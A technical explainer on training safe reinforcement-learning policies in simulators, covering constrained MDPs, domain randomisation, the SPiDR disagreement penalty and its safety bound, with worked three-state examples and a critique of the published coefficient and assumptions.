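# Penalising cost by the disagreement among simulators to train safe policies

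## Safe policies trained in simulators: the problem and the terms

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards the ones that score well. The resulting controller is called a policy. Early trials on a physical machine would break things, so engineers usually train the policy in a simulator and then copy it onto the machine. No simulator matches the machine exactly, so a policy that keeps to a safety limit in simulation may violate it in reality. One remedy is to train on many slightly different simulators and add a penalty to the safety cost wherever their predictions disagree.

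*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a concrete case of the problem. A small remote-controlled race car has to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. Hitting an obstacle incurs a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy on impact, and leaving the rectangular arena incurs a cost of 1 per time step. Policies trained on a range of simulators, without a penalty for disagreement among them, stayed within the limit on total cost in simulation but went far over it on the real track. They also often overshot the goal.

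### The constrained problem

At every time step the system is in some state s, which for the car means its position, heading and velocity. The policy π chooses an action a (steering and throttle), possibly at random. The system then moves to a next state drawn from a probability distribution p(· | s, a), known as the dynamics. Each step also yields a reward r and a cost c. The reward measures progress on the task; the car gains reward by getting closer to the goal and loses a little for abrupt control. The cost measures harm and lies between zero and some maximum. Keeping the two separate lets the designer limit total harm without deciding how many metres of progress a crash is worth.

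Later steps count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies whatever happens at step t by γ^t. With γ = 0.9 a cost of 1 counts in full now and as 0.35 ten steps later, and a cost of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Adding up the discounted rewards and costs, and averaging over all the ways a run can go, gives

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]  and  C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c_t ].

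C(π) is the cost return. The problem is then to

maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget, the largest cost return that counts as safe. This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Both quantities depend on the dynamics as well as on the policy. The limit has to hold under the dynamics of the true system, written p\*, while training can use only simulated ones. As and colleagues require it to hold on first contact, with no earlier trial on the real machine, which is what roboticists call zero-shot transfer.

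### A limit on the average run

C(π) is an expectation, so limiting it does not limit the cost of any single run. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) illustrates this with a budget of 25 and a hundred runs. If ninety runs have a cost of 0 and ten have a cost of 100 each, the mean is 10 and the policy is within budget, even though one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

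They also measured the worst runs of five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. The highest-cost tenth of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. These figures should be read with care because nearly all of the policies also exceeded the budget on average. The clearest example is an algorithm called CPO on one of the tasks, where its mean cost was 19, within the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

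As and colleagues limit the expected total cost, so a proof that their policies are safe is a proof about the average run. Someone who cannot tolerate even one bad crash needs a different constraint. Other papers use stricter ones. *SteinGate* (2026) limits the expectation of a chosen function of each run's total cost, which can give more weight to high-cost runs. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the cost of each action according to the remaining budget and time.

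### A family of simulators and its average

A car simulator has settings such as mass, tyre friction and motor strength. We write ξ for one list of values for these settings and p̂_ξ for the resulting dynamics. The models for all the lists an engineer considers possible form a simulator family, and a finite number of models drawn from it form an ensemble.

The difference between p̂_ξ and p\* is the sim-to-real gap. People use the phrase loosely for both the simulator's error and its consequences. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish the difference between the environments from the difference in a given policy's performance in them. A bad simulator does little damage if the policy never relies on what the simulator gets wrong. But training for reward can also produce behaviour that works only because of a modelling error, and then the damage can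 be large.

The standard approach is domain randomisation, in which the engineer draws many settings ξ from a distribution μ and trains one policy on all the resulting simulators together. With a safety limit, the problem is to maximise the average of J over the drawn simulators, subject to the average of C being at most d. Running the simulators in parallel makes this fast, and the technique has a strong record on reward. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces it from a 2017 detector that located real objects after training on synthetic images alone to a robot hand that handled a physical Rubik's Cube. However, *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) states that domain randomisation gives no guarantee of safety at deployment, and the race car example shows what can happen without one.

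One reason is the averaging. Suppose five simulators differ only in tyre grip, and a policy has cost returns of 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 in them. The average is 20, which is within a budget of 25. But if the real track is as slippery as the first simulator, the real cost return is 60. Training on the worst simulators instead of the average would account for this, but He and Xu point out that it sacrifices performance unnecessarily when the real track is less slippery.

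A subtler problem is that all the simulators can share an error. Changing the friction value in a physics engine does not change its equations, and *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned and engineered simulators, gives this as the reason randomisation is often insufficient for dynamics. Aljalbout and colleagues list many such shared faults. Most robot simulators treat every part as perfectly rigid and simplify contact between surfaces. They rarely include the battery, whose voltage drops under load and weakens the motors. He and Xu cite 2018 work on four-legged robots in which randomising the dynamics was not enough, and transfer succeeded only after the engineers improved the motor model.

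As and colleagues tested whether a wider family of training simulators would help. In a simulated version of the race car task, the training simulators used a simplified car model that leaves out the interaction between tyre and ground, while the test simulator included tyre forces. They widened the range of the throttle parameter in stages, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The policies still broke the limit at every width, because varying the throttle parameter does not add the missing tyre forces to the model.

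### An example small enough to compute

The same paper contains a toy problem in which the shared error is the only thing wrong. Three states sit at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The system starts at 0, moves after one step to 1 or 2, and stays there. State 1 yields a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step; state 2 yields neither. At the start the policy chooses between two actions, here A and B. With γ = 0.9, landing in state 1 costs 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 in total. Setting the size of the model error to 0.1 gives a budget of 5.4 and these figures:

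| Action | Chance of state 1 in every simulator | Simulated cost return | Chance of state 1 on the true system | True cost return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

Training picks A, which earns more reward and has a simulated cost exactly equal to the budget. On the true system, A's cost is 6.3, which is over the budget, so only B is safe. All the simulators give identical probabilities, so it makes no difference how the engineer draws or weights the simulators.

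Four quantities explain where the missing 0.9 comes from, and the general proof uses the same four.

**Discounted occupancy** is the share of its time that a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) π(a | s) Σ γ^t P(state s at step t).

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. Under action A in the simulators, the shares are 0.1 for the start, 0.54 for state 1 and 0.36 for state 2. Multiplying each share by the cost in that state, adding the results and dividing by (1 − γ) gives the cost return, 0.54 / 0.1 = 5.4. Occupancy matters because the harm from a modelling error is proportional to how often the policy encounters it.

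**The cost value function**, V_c(s), is the expected total discounted cost of following a policy from state s onwards. On the true system, it is 10 in state 1, which incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever, and 0 in state 2.

**A Lipschitz constant** is the steepest slope of a function, or the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. A path whose steepest part climbs or falls 2 metres over a distance of 10 metres has a constant of 0.2. In the toy problem, V_c changes by 10 between two states that are 1 apart, and no other pair gives a steeper slope, so its constant is 10. For a car, the slope is steep at the edge of an obstacle, where a few centimetres separate a clean pass from a crash.

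**The L1-Wasserstein distance** compares two probability distributions. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. After action A, state 1 has probability 0.6 in the simulators and 0.7 in the true system, so 0.1 of the probability has to move a distance of 1, which gives an L1-Wasserstein distance of 0.1. The model discrepancy is this distance between a simulator's next-state distribution and the true one, at a given state and action.

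Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, show why the Wasserstein distance suits this purpose better than the usual alternatives. If the real system jumps 1 metre left or right at random and a model has it jumping 1.1 metres, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. If the model has it jumping 5 metres, the distance is 4. Total variation, which measures how much two distributions fail to overlap, equals its maximum of 1 in both cases, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite in both, so neither distinguishes the small error from the large one.

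Asadi and colleagues also use Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, a theorem which implies that if a function has Lipschitz constant L, its averages under two distributions differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between them. In the toy problem this bound is 10 × 0.1 = 1. The actual difference equals the bound, since the expected cost from the next state onwards is 6 under the simulators' probabilities and 7 under the true ones. The next state comes one step later, so discounting reduces the difference to 0.9, which is the whole gap between 5.4 and 6.3.

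### Charging for the error in advance

The remedy is to add a penalty for this shortfall to each step's cost before training starts. The penalty is large where the simulators may be far from the true system and small where they are reliable, and the resulting surrogate cost replaces the ordinary cost in the constraint. If the penalty always covers the possible underestimate, a policy that meets the budget on the surrogate cost also meets it on the true system. In the toy problem, adding 0.9 at the start is enough. This raises the simulated cost return of A to 6.3, which is over the budget, and that of B to 5.4, which is just within it, so training now picks the safe action.

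That calculation used the true probabilities, which nobody has for a real car. The penalty has to use a quantity an engineer can compute, and the natural candidate is the ensemble's disagreement about the next state. But the toy simulators all make the same wrong prediction, so it is far from obvious that disagreement will work.

Even if the theorem is correct, safety on the actual machine needs separate evidence. Tangri and Calliess object that this type of guarantee covers the training procedure and its assumed set of models, but does not establish that a particular policy is safe in a particular environment.

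Caution also reduces reward. On the true system, B earns a reward of 5.4 while A earns 6.3, a loss that the budget makes unavoidable. A penalty that is only slightly too large has a worse effect. If 1 is added at the start instead of 0.9, B also goes over the budget, and training has no acceptable policy left.

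## From model error to an inflated cost: the bound and its proof

In the three-state example, adding 0.9 to the cost of the first step exactly offset the simulators' error. As and colleagues extend that calculation to any simulator family, with errors possible at every step. They prove that a policy whose inflated cost is within the budget also stays within the budget on the true system. The proof takes about a page, and most of the difficulty is in its assumptions. One coefficient in the published formula is larger than the proof requires.

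### Replacing one move at a time

Fix a policy π and one simulator ξ. Imagine runs in which the simulator makes the first j moves and the true system makes all the later ones, and write W_j for their expected total discounted cost. With j = 0 the true system makes every move, so W_0 is the true cost return, C\*(π). As j grows, W_j approaches the simulated cost return, C_ξ(π), because discounting shrinks whatever the late moves contribute. The gap between the two is the sum of all the small changes along the way:

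C\*(π) − C_ξ(π) = (W_0 − W_1) + (W_1 − W_2) + (W_2 − W_3) + …

The middle terms of the sum cancel in pairs, leaving only the first and last, and the result is known as the telescoping lemma.

Each bracket is easy to work out. The runs behind W_j and W_{j+1} both use the simulator up to step j, so until then they visit the same states with the same probabilities and incur the same costs. They differ only in the move from step j to step j + 1. After that move both continue on the true system, where the expected cost from a state s′ onwards is V_c(s′). Let

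g_ξ(s, a) = (average of V_c(s′) if the true system makes the move) − (average of V_c(s′) if simulator ξ makes it).

This is the amount by which one simulated move understates the future cost. The move arrives at step j + 1, so the bracket equals γ^(j+1) times the average of g_ξ(s_j, a_j). Adding up all the brackets gives

C\*(π) − C_ξ(π) = γ E_ξ[ Σ γ^t g_ξ(s_t, a_t) ],

where E_ξ is the average over runs in simulator ξ. Nothing has been approximated so far. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, give this proof in full for rewards, and the version for costs is the same with the letters changed.

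The result is one of a group of theorems called simulation lemmas. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the original to Kearns and Singh (2002), who were studying efficient exploration and asked how far to trust a model built from a limited number of visits to each state.

*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) states the lemma with the roles of the two systems exchanged, using runs on the true system and the value function of the model. An engineer can study a simulator's value function directly, but this form also requires knowing which states the policy visits in reality, and in zero-shot transfer nobody knows that before deployment. For this reason, As and colleagues use runs in the simulator, which can be generated in any number, and accept that V_c then belongs to the true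 system and is unknown.

### From an unknown value function to a distance

Since V_c is unknown, so is g_ξ. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality replaces it with something simpler. If V_c has Lipschitz constant L_C, then

|g_ξ(s, a)| ≤ L_C D_ξ(s, a),

where D_ξ(s, a) is the model discrepancy of simulator ξ. Putting this into the telescoping lemma and averaging over the simulators, with E_μ for the average over settings ξ drawn from μ, gives Lemma 4.1 of the paper:

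C\*(π) ≤ E_μ[C_ξ(π)] + γ L_C E_μ E_ξ[ Σ γ^t D_ξ(s_t, a_t) ].

The true cost return is at most the simulated one plus a correction for the errors that the policy encounters.

The duality step discards the direction of a model error and whether the error affects safety. A simulator that places the car 10 centimetres too close to an obstacle overestimates the real cost, and one that places it 10 centimetres too far away underestimates it. The bound adds the same correction in both cases because the discrepancy is the same size. It also adds the full correction for errors in parts of the state that have no bearing on safety.

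### The surrogate cost and the theorem

The right-hand side of the lemma has the form of a cost return: a discounted sum, averaged over simulated runs, of the ordinary cost plus a second quantity. So an engineer can move the correction into the cost itself and train as usual. The surrogate cost is

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ L_C max_ξ D_ξ(s, a),

with the maximum taken over the whole simulator family.

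The lemma would also hold if each simulator's runs used only that simulator's own discrepancy. As and colleagues take the maximum over the family because nobody can measure a simulator's discrepancy without data from the true system, and a single upper limit covers them all. The maximum also gives every simulator the same cost function. But one poor model raises the penalty in the runs of the good ones, and adding simulators to the family can never lower the penalty.

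Write C̃_ξ(π) for the cost return in simulator ξ with c̃ in place of c. Since the maximum is at least as large as each D_ξ, Lemma 4.1 gives

C\*(π) ≤ E_μ[C̃_ξ(π)]

for every policy π. If training then enforces E_μ[C̃_ξ(π)] ≤ d, the true cost return is also at most d. This is Theorem 4.2. As and colleagues state it for the policy with the highest simulated reward among those that meet the limit, but the inequality does not depend on the reward at all. A training run that stops early still produces a safe policy, provided that the policy is within the budget on the surrogate cost.

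The guarantee also holds whichever simulators are chosen. The inequality C\*(π) ≤ C̃_ξ(π) holds for each simulator separately, so it holds for the average over any number of them with any weights, even for an unlucky draw of ten. Estimation error can still break the guarantee, because the theorem treats each cost return as an exact expectation, while a training program estimates it from a finite number of runs.

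Any larger penalty is also safe, because increasing c̃ at some states can only increase C̃_ξ(π), which was already an upper bound. An engineer can therefore replace the exact discrepancy with any quantity that is never smaller. The algorithm relies on this when it replaces the whole term γ L_C max D_ξ with the variance of an ensemble's predictions, multiplied by a penalty weight λ.

### The coefficient in the published formula

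In the paper, the penalty in c̃ is γ L_C/(1 − γ) times max D_ξ, rather than γ L_C max D_ξ. This makes it 10 times larger at γ = 0.9 and 100 times larger at γ = 0.99. The conference slides by As and colleagues give the same coefficient, so it is not an isolated misprint.

The extra factor comes from a change of convention halfway through. The paper writes Lemma 4.1 with the discounted occupancy, normalised so that its weights add up to 1. An average under these weights is 1 − γ times the discounted sum, so the lemma correctly has γ L_C/(1 − γ) in front of the average. The next step puts c and the penalty together inside that average, but the average of c is 1 − γ times the cost return. Dividing the whole average by 1 − γ recovers the cost return, and the penalty then needs only the coefficient γ L_C. The proof of Theorem 4.2 in the appendix uses the total that this smaller coefficient produces.

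Two earlier papers with the same kind of proof agree. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) bound the expected cost of a policy trained in a learned model. Their inflated cost per step is c + γβu, where u is an upper bound on the distance between the learned and the true predictions, and β measures the size or steepness of the value function, as L_C does. They also use an occupancy that adds up to 1, and they put the factor 1/(1 − γ) outside the bracket, so it multiplies both the cost and the penalty. (One intermediate line in their appendix drops a factor of 1/(1 − γ), but their final inequality is correct.) Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward instead of adding one to the cost. They use an occupancy that adds up to 1/(1 − γ), and their coefficient is also γ times the constant for the value function,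 with no additional factor.

The published version is conservative. This does not affect the paper's experiments, because the weight λ absorbs the whole coefficient and the experimenters choose λ empirically. But anyone who calculates the penalty from the printed formula will get a much more cautious policy than necessary, or no policy at all.

### The three-state example with an exact penalty

The three-state problem shows how much the coefficient matters. The model error is now 0.05 instead of 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the paper's budget of γ/(1 − γ) × (0.5 + error) is 9 × 0.55 = 4.95. Action A leads to the costly state with probability 0.55 in every simulator and 0.60 on the true system. For action B the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.55.

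The simulators are wrong only about the first move, where the discrepancy is 0.05 for both actions. The penalty therefore applies once, at the start. The Lipschitz constant is still 10, so the required penalty is 0.9 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.45, but the printed coefficient gives 4.5.

| Action | Simulated cost return | True cost return | Surrogate with penalty 0.45 | Surrogate with penalty 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
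| A | 4.95 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 9.45 |
| B | 4.50 | 4.95 | 4.95 | 9.00 |

As before, domain randomisation picks A, which is just within the budget in simulation but over it in reality. With the penalty of 0.45, the surrogate equals the true cost return for both actions, so training rejects A and picks B. Mixing the two actions at random does not help, because any share of A takes both the surrogate and the true cost return over the budget. With the penalty of 4.5, neither action qualifies, so training has no acceptable policy.

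As and colleagues designed the example to work for any error up to 0.25, however small, so domain randomisation can break the limit even when every simulator is almost perfect. The violation shrinks with the error and is nine times the error at γ = 0.9. But a policy trained for reward tends to use the whole budget, so even a slight underestimate of its cost puts it over the limit. Action B stays within the budget only if its penalty is at most nine times the error, but the printed coefficient makes the penalty ninety times the error, so the problem has no solution for any error above zero.

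### How many good policies the penalty excludes

Theorem 4.2 guarantees safety but does not limit the loss of reward, which As and colleagues point out depends on the cost and reward functions. The proof of Lemma 4.1 partly addresses this by bounding the absolute difference between the true and simulated cost returns, so the simulators cannot overestimate the cost by more than the correction either.

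Let P(π) be the total penalty that policy π can expect to incur in simulation, with discounting. Then

E_μ[C̃_ξ(π)] = E_μ[C_ξ(π)] + P(π) ≤ C\*(π) + 2P(π).

Hence every policy whose true cost return is at most d − 2P(π) stays within the budget on the surrogate cost. With a budget of 25, training can still choose a policy with an expected penalty of 3 if its true cost return is 19 or less. The bound subtracts P(π) twice because the simulators may overestimate the cost return by up to P(π), and the surrogate cost then adds the penalty.

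The factor of 2 cannot be improved in general. If the error in the three-state example is reversed, so that the true probabilities of the costly state are 0.05 lower than the simulated ones, the true cost returns are 4.50 for A and 4.05 for B, and both actions are safe. The surrogates do not change, so training still rejects A and accepts B. The formula puts the cutoff at 4.95 − 2 × 0.45 = 4.05, which is exactly B's true cost return. The penalty therefore excludes a safe action that earns more reward, and nobody could tell from the simulators alone which direction the error takes.

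Training may not choose a good policy even when one is available, because it ranks policies by their simulated reward, which may also be wrong. As and colleagues assume that the value function for reward also has a Lipschitz constant, L_J, which the safety proof does not use. By the same argument as for costs, a policy's simulated reward is then wrong by at most (L_J/L_C) P(π). The chosen policy's real reward may therefore be lower than another available policy's, but by at most L_J/L_C times the sum of their expected penalties. The constraint partly limits this gap, because costs are never negative and so the chosen policy's expected penalty cannot exceed d.

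Yu and colleagues obtain a cleaner result by penalising the reward. Their learned policy's true return is at least that of any other policy minus twice the other policy's expected penalty. However, their problem has no safety limit. An engineer who wanted guarantees on both safety and return could inflate the cost and also reduce the reward, but this would make the policy more cautious.

### Long horizons and problems with no solution

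Theorem 4.2 assumes that at least one policy meets the limit on the surrogate cost. This assumption can fail even when many policies are safe in reality, and it is more likely to fail when the horizon is long.

If the worst discrepancy in the family is at least δ at every state and action, every policy incurs a total penalty of at least γ L_C δ/(1 − γ). With a budget of 25, a Lipschitz constant of 10 per metre and γ = 0.99, this penalty is at least 990δ, with δ in metres. A policy can then meet the budget only if δ is below about 2.5 centimetres per step, and near that limit its simulated cost must be close to zero. The limit on δ is about 28 centimetres at γ = 0.9, and a quarter of a millimetre with the printed coefficient at γ = 0.99.

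These figures are for a fixed L_C, but L_C often grows with the horizon too. In the three-state example it equals 1/(1 − γ), since a system that lands in the costly state stays there. The total penalty can then grow with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), or with its cube if the printed coefficient is used. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same quadratic growth for the classical simulation lemma and cites it as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time. Those methods restart each short simulation from a state recorded on the real system. Zero-shot transfer has no such recordings, so the runs have to be long and the errors accumulate.

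Ma and colleagues warn that their own theoretical penalty has the same problem and can be so large that no policy meets the limit. According to As and colleagues, the only remedies are a better simulator or careful learning on the real system. This failure is at least visible before deployment, because training cannot find a policy within the budget. But the failure alone is not enough to tell whether the task is really dangerous or the penalty is merely too large.

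### Whether the other assumptions hold

The proof also requires the discrepancy to be finite at every state and action. This assumption hardly needs defending, since two predictions cannot be infinitely far apart in a bounded arena with bounded speeds. As and colleagues defend it by pointing to robots that already work after training in current simulators. But a finite discrepancy can still be far too large for the budget, and successful transfer on other tasks does not show how large it is on this one.

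The bound also assumes that the true system and the simulators share the same states, cost function and starting conditions, and differ only in their dynamics. If the real car starts from slightly different positions, the bound needs one more term, L_C times the distance between the two distributions of starting positions. A hidden variable is harder to handle. If battery voltage affects the motors but is not part of the state, the next state depends on more than s and a, so there is no single distribution p\*(· | s, a) to compare the simulator with.

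The Lipschitz assumption is the weakest point. As and colleagues assume that V_c is Lipschitz with constant L_C for every policy, on the true system and in all the simulators. Yu and colleagues offer the corresponding assumption as one of two options and call it "generally impossible to verify" in their setting.

Taken literally, it is false for most continuous systems. For example, a policy might brake when an obstacle is less than 1 metre away and accelerate otherwise. At 0.99 metres the car brakes and stops in time. At 1.01 metres it accelerates for one more step and may then be too fast to stop. The expected cost jumps at the threshold, and moving the two starting points closer together does not shrink the jump, so the slope has no upper limit. Such a policy exists wherever a single action affects the future cost.

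The proof needs less than this. It applies the inequality to one policy at a time, so L_C only has to cover the policies that training might return. A neural network usually produces actions that vary continuously with the state, which rules out perfectly sharp thresholds. It can still approximate one closely, and L_C is then finite but very large. The engineer also cannot choose L_C before training and leave it unchanged, because training may move towards policies with steeper value functions.

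All-or-nothing costs cause the same problem even with a smooth policy. The race car incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside the arena. With γ = 0.99, its future cost is 0 if it comes to rest just inside the line and 100 if it comes to rest just outside. Between two such positions 2 millimetres apart, the slope is 50,000 per metre, and it is steeper if they are closer together. Random disturbances do not remove the jump, because V_c includes the cost of the current step, which jumps at the line regardless of what happens next.

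A designer can fix this particular fault by making the cost rise linearly from 0 to 1 over the last 10 centimetres inside the line, so that the immediate cost has a slope of at most 10 per metre. The new cost is never lower than the old one, so a policy that is safe under the new cost is also safe under the old. However, driving near the edge now uses up some of the car's budget, which makes the policy more cautious there.

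No redesign of the cost removes the jumps that come from the dynamics. A robot's foot either clears a kerb or catches on it, and a millimetre can decide between a normal step and a fall. Asadi and colleagues show how the dynamics enter. They study a system without a choice of actions and let K be the largest factor by which one step can magnify a small difference between two states. If every prediction is within a Wasserstein distance Δ of the truth, and the reward has Lipschitz constant K_R, the error in the value function is at most

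γ K_R Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)).

Here K_R/(1 − γK) replaces L_C, and the remaining factor, γΔ/(1 − γ), is the total of an error Δ at every step with the smaller coefficient, so the formula is a further check on that coefficient. It also distinguishes easy systems from hard ones. With γ = 0.99 and K = 0.9, differences die out and the value function is about 9 times as steep as the reward. With K = 1 it can be 100 times as steep. If differences grow by 2 per cent per step, γK exceeds 1, the underlying sum diverges and the formula gives no bound. Jiang names linear control, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, as a setting in which the value function is smooth by construction, but a legged robot in contact with the ground is far from that setting.

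As and colleagues are also slightly inconsistent in how they measure distance between states. They add up the differences in all the components of the state for the slope of V_c, but use the straight-line distance for the Wasserstein distance. The sum can exceed the straight-line distance by a factor of up to the square root of the number of components, so L_C has to increase by up to that factor for the duality step to hold. The factor is 6 for a state with 36 components, which the extra 1/(1 − γ) in the printed coefficient would more than cover at γ = 0.99.

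### Using the size of the cost instead of its slope

An engineer who cannot justify any value of L_C has an alternative that works for every bounded cost, including all-or-nothing ones. Since the cost per step lies between 0 and c_max, V_c lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), whatever its shape. If the total variation between two predictions is t, the average of V_c can differ between them by at most t × c_max/(1 − γ). The penalty then becomes

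γ c_max/(1 − γ) × (total variation between the simulated and the true prediction).

Here a factor of 1/(1 − γ) does belong in the per-step penalty, because it is part of the limit on V_c. Yu and colleagues prefer this version unless they have prior knowledge of the problem, because bounded rewards are a very mild assumption.

In the three-state example, using total variation does not increase the penalty. The total variation is 0.05 and V_c is at most 10, so the penalty is again 0.45. For a physical machine, however, the penalty can become too large to be useful. If a simulator and the true system each move to one definite next position and these differ by a millimetre, the total variation is 1, its maximum. With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty is then 9 at every step, and the penalties from two steps add up to more than 10, the highest possible cost return. Jiang likewise notes that when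 a learned model predicts a single next state, a small prediction error does not imply a small total variation.

Randomness in the dynamics reduces the penalty. If both predictions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, a shift of 1 millimetre between their means gives a total variation of about 0.04 and a penalty of 0.36 per step. That is tolerable for a step or two, but over a whole run it adds up to 3.6 out of a possible 10.

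Lobel and Parr show that the usual bound of this type is looser than it has to be. The standard argument allows the model to misplace a fresh share t of the probability at every step, and over a long run this amounts to more than all the probability there is. They track how much the two distributions over states still overlap, which is at least (1 − t)^n after n steps. For a known cost between 0 and 1, the largest possible error in the cost return is then

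1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − t)),

whereas the standard bound is γt/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and t = 0.01, the standard bound is 99 out of a possible 100, which is practically useless, and theirs is 49.75. With t = 0.05 the figures are 495 and about 83.

They construct two systems that attain their bound, which proves that it cannot be improved. In terms of costs, one state incurs a cost of 1 per step and another incurs none. The true system stays in the costly state forever, while the simulated one moves to the free state with probability 0.01 per step. Starting from the costly state, the true cost return is 100 and the simulated one is 50.25.

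The surrogate cost also gives the right answer here. The penalty in the costly state is 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.99 per step, and the simulated system spends a discounted total of 50.25 steps there, so the penalty adds 49.75 and the surrogate cost return is exactly 100. The surrogate is exact because the penalty stops once the simulated system reaches the free state, where the model is correct. If the model also had an error of the same size in the free state, the penalty would continue for the rest of the run and the surrogate would reach 149.25, far above any cost the true system could incur.

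## Estimating the penalty from disagreement among simulators

Calculating either L_C or D_ξ requires data from the true system, so As and colleagues replace the whole penalty γ L_C max D_ξ with λv(s, a). Here λ is the penalty weight and v measures how far apart an ensemble's predictions of the next state are. Computing v requires only a simulator, but the substitute is good only if the simulators tend to be wrong where they disagree and right where they agree.

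### The algorithm, line by line

The algorithm is called SPiDR, and it changes only the way ordinary domain randomisation collects its data:

1. Draw N settings ξ from μ, one for each of N simulations that run in parallel. For each simulation, draw n more settings, which form its ensemble.
2. In each simulation, let the policy choose an action a at the current state s.
3. Carry out the action in that simulation's own simulator, which returns a next state, a reward and a cost.
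4. Carry out the same action from the same state s in the n ensemble members, and record their next states s_1, …, s_n.
5. Take the variance of each component of these n next states and add the variances up. The total is v(s, a).
6. Replace the cost c with c + λv.
7. Store the state, action, reward and new cost, and continue from the next state found in line 3.
8. Pass the stored runs to any CMDP solver.

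The n extra next states affect only the penalty. Every member starts each step from the same state, so the members cannot drift apart over a run, and v measures their disagreement about a single step. The proof requires a one-step measure because it adds up one-step errors.

Suppose three members predict that the race car will be 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04 metres along the track, with speeds of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres per second. The variances are 0.0004 and 0.01, so v is 0.0104, and with λ = 10 the penalty adds 0.104 to the step's cost. Speed contributes 96 per cent of v. If the engineer recorded position in centimetres, its variance would be 4 and speed would contribute almost nothing to v, so the choice of units affects how much each disagreement adds to the penalty.

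As and colleagues mapped v for a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. The estimate grew with the force applied to the cart. For any nonzero force, v was largest when the pole was near upright, where a small difference in the dynamics quickly becomes a large one.

### The theorem behind the estimate

Let p_μ be the distribution of the next state when one draws a simulator at random from μ and lets it make the move. As and colleagues' Theorem C.8 makes three assumptions:

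- The true system and every simulator lie within a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of ε from p_μ.
- No two states are farther apart than some distance w.
- At every state and action, the n sampled next states lie on average at least c₃ from their mean, where c₃ is greater than zero.

Then, for any given state and action, with probability at least 1 − α,

max_ξ D_ξ(s, a) ≤ C₁ v(s, a) + C₂ ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

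The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at most the average distance between states drawn from them, however the states are paired. The proof uses the crudest pairing, which draws the simulated and real next states independently, so the discrepancy is at most the average distance between these two states. By the triangle inequality, this average is at most the simulated state's average distance from the mean of the n samples plus the real state's average distance from the same mean.

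Both averages involve distributions that the n samples do not come from. The KL condition allows the proof to replace each of them with p_μ, at the price of some terms in ε. A standard result on sampling then replaces p_μ with the n samples themselves, at the price of terms that shrink as n grows. Write m for the samples' average distance from their mean and V for the variance of those distances. The bound is now

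2m + 4√(Vε) + (4/3)wε + terms in n.

The algorithm uses a variance, so the last step turns distances into squared distances. Since m is at least c₃, m is at most m²/c₃. Also, 4√(Vε) is at most 2V/c₃ + 2c₃ε. If the variances divide by n, m² + V equals v, which gives C₁ = 2/c₃ and C₂ = 4w/3 + 2c₃.

The bound is loose because the first step uses a crude plan. If a simulator is perfect and its next state is random, the discrepancy is zero, but the bound still includes the distance between two independent draws.

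### How demanding the conditions are

ε is as hard to find as the discrepancy that it helps to bound, because it includes the divergence between p_μ and the true system. As and colleagues argue that it should be small in practice, since engineers choose the range of settings from their knowledge of the machine. But the algorithm adds only λv to the cost, with no separate term for ε. A large enough λ does cover the missing term, because v is never below c₃². Working out how large λ must be again requires ε, along with L_C.

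The terms in n are a bigger problem than they appear. The sampling result applies to distributions over a finite number S of states, and C₃ and C₄ grow with S. Even in the three-state example, it takes about 375,000 samples for the largest of these terms to fall to 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence. Once S exceeds n, that term is more than three times w, although no discrepancy can exceed w. A coarse grid with ten values for each of the cart-pole's four state components has 10,000 states, so with an ensemble of 8 the theorem gives no useful limit. The argument fails for continuous states, because the KL divergence from a finite set of sampled points to a continuous distribution is infinite.

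A smaller gap is that the probability 1 − α applies to one state and action at a time, whereas the safety proof needs the penalty to be large enough for all of them at once. With finitely many states and actions, a somewhat larger constant fixes this.

The KL condition is hardest to meet when each simulator is deterministic, as most physics engines are once their settings are fixed. If friction varies continuously and changes the next state, p_μ spreads its probability over a continuous range while each simulator puts all of its probability on one point, so the divergence is infinite. With M equally likely simulators that all predict different next states, the divergence is log M, and for M ≥ 3 the term C₂ε alone exceeds w. The true system must also meet the condition, so if it is deterministic too, its next state must exactly match one that some simulator predicts.

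As and colleagues defend the minimum spread c₃ by pointing out that real systems have process and sensor noise. However, c₃ concerns the simulators' predictions, and noise in the real machine does not spread those out. Adding noise to the simulators would raise v without revealing anything about their errors.

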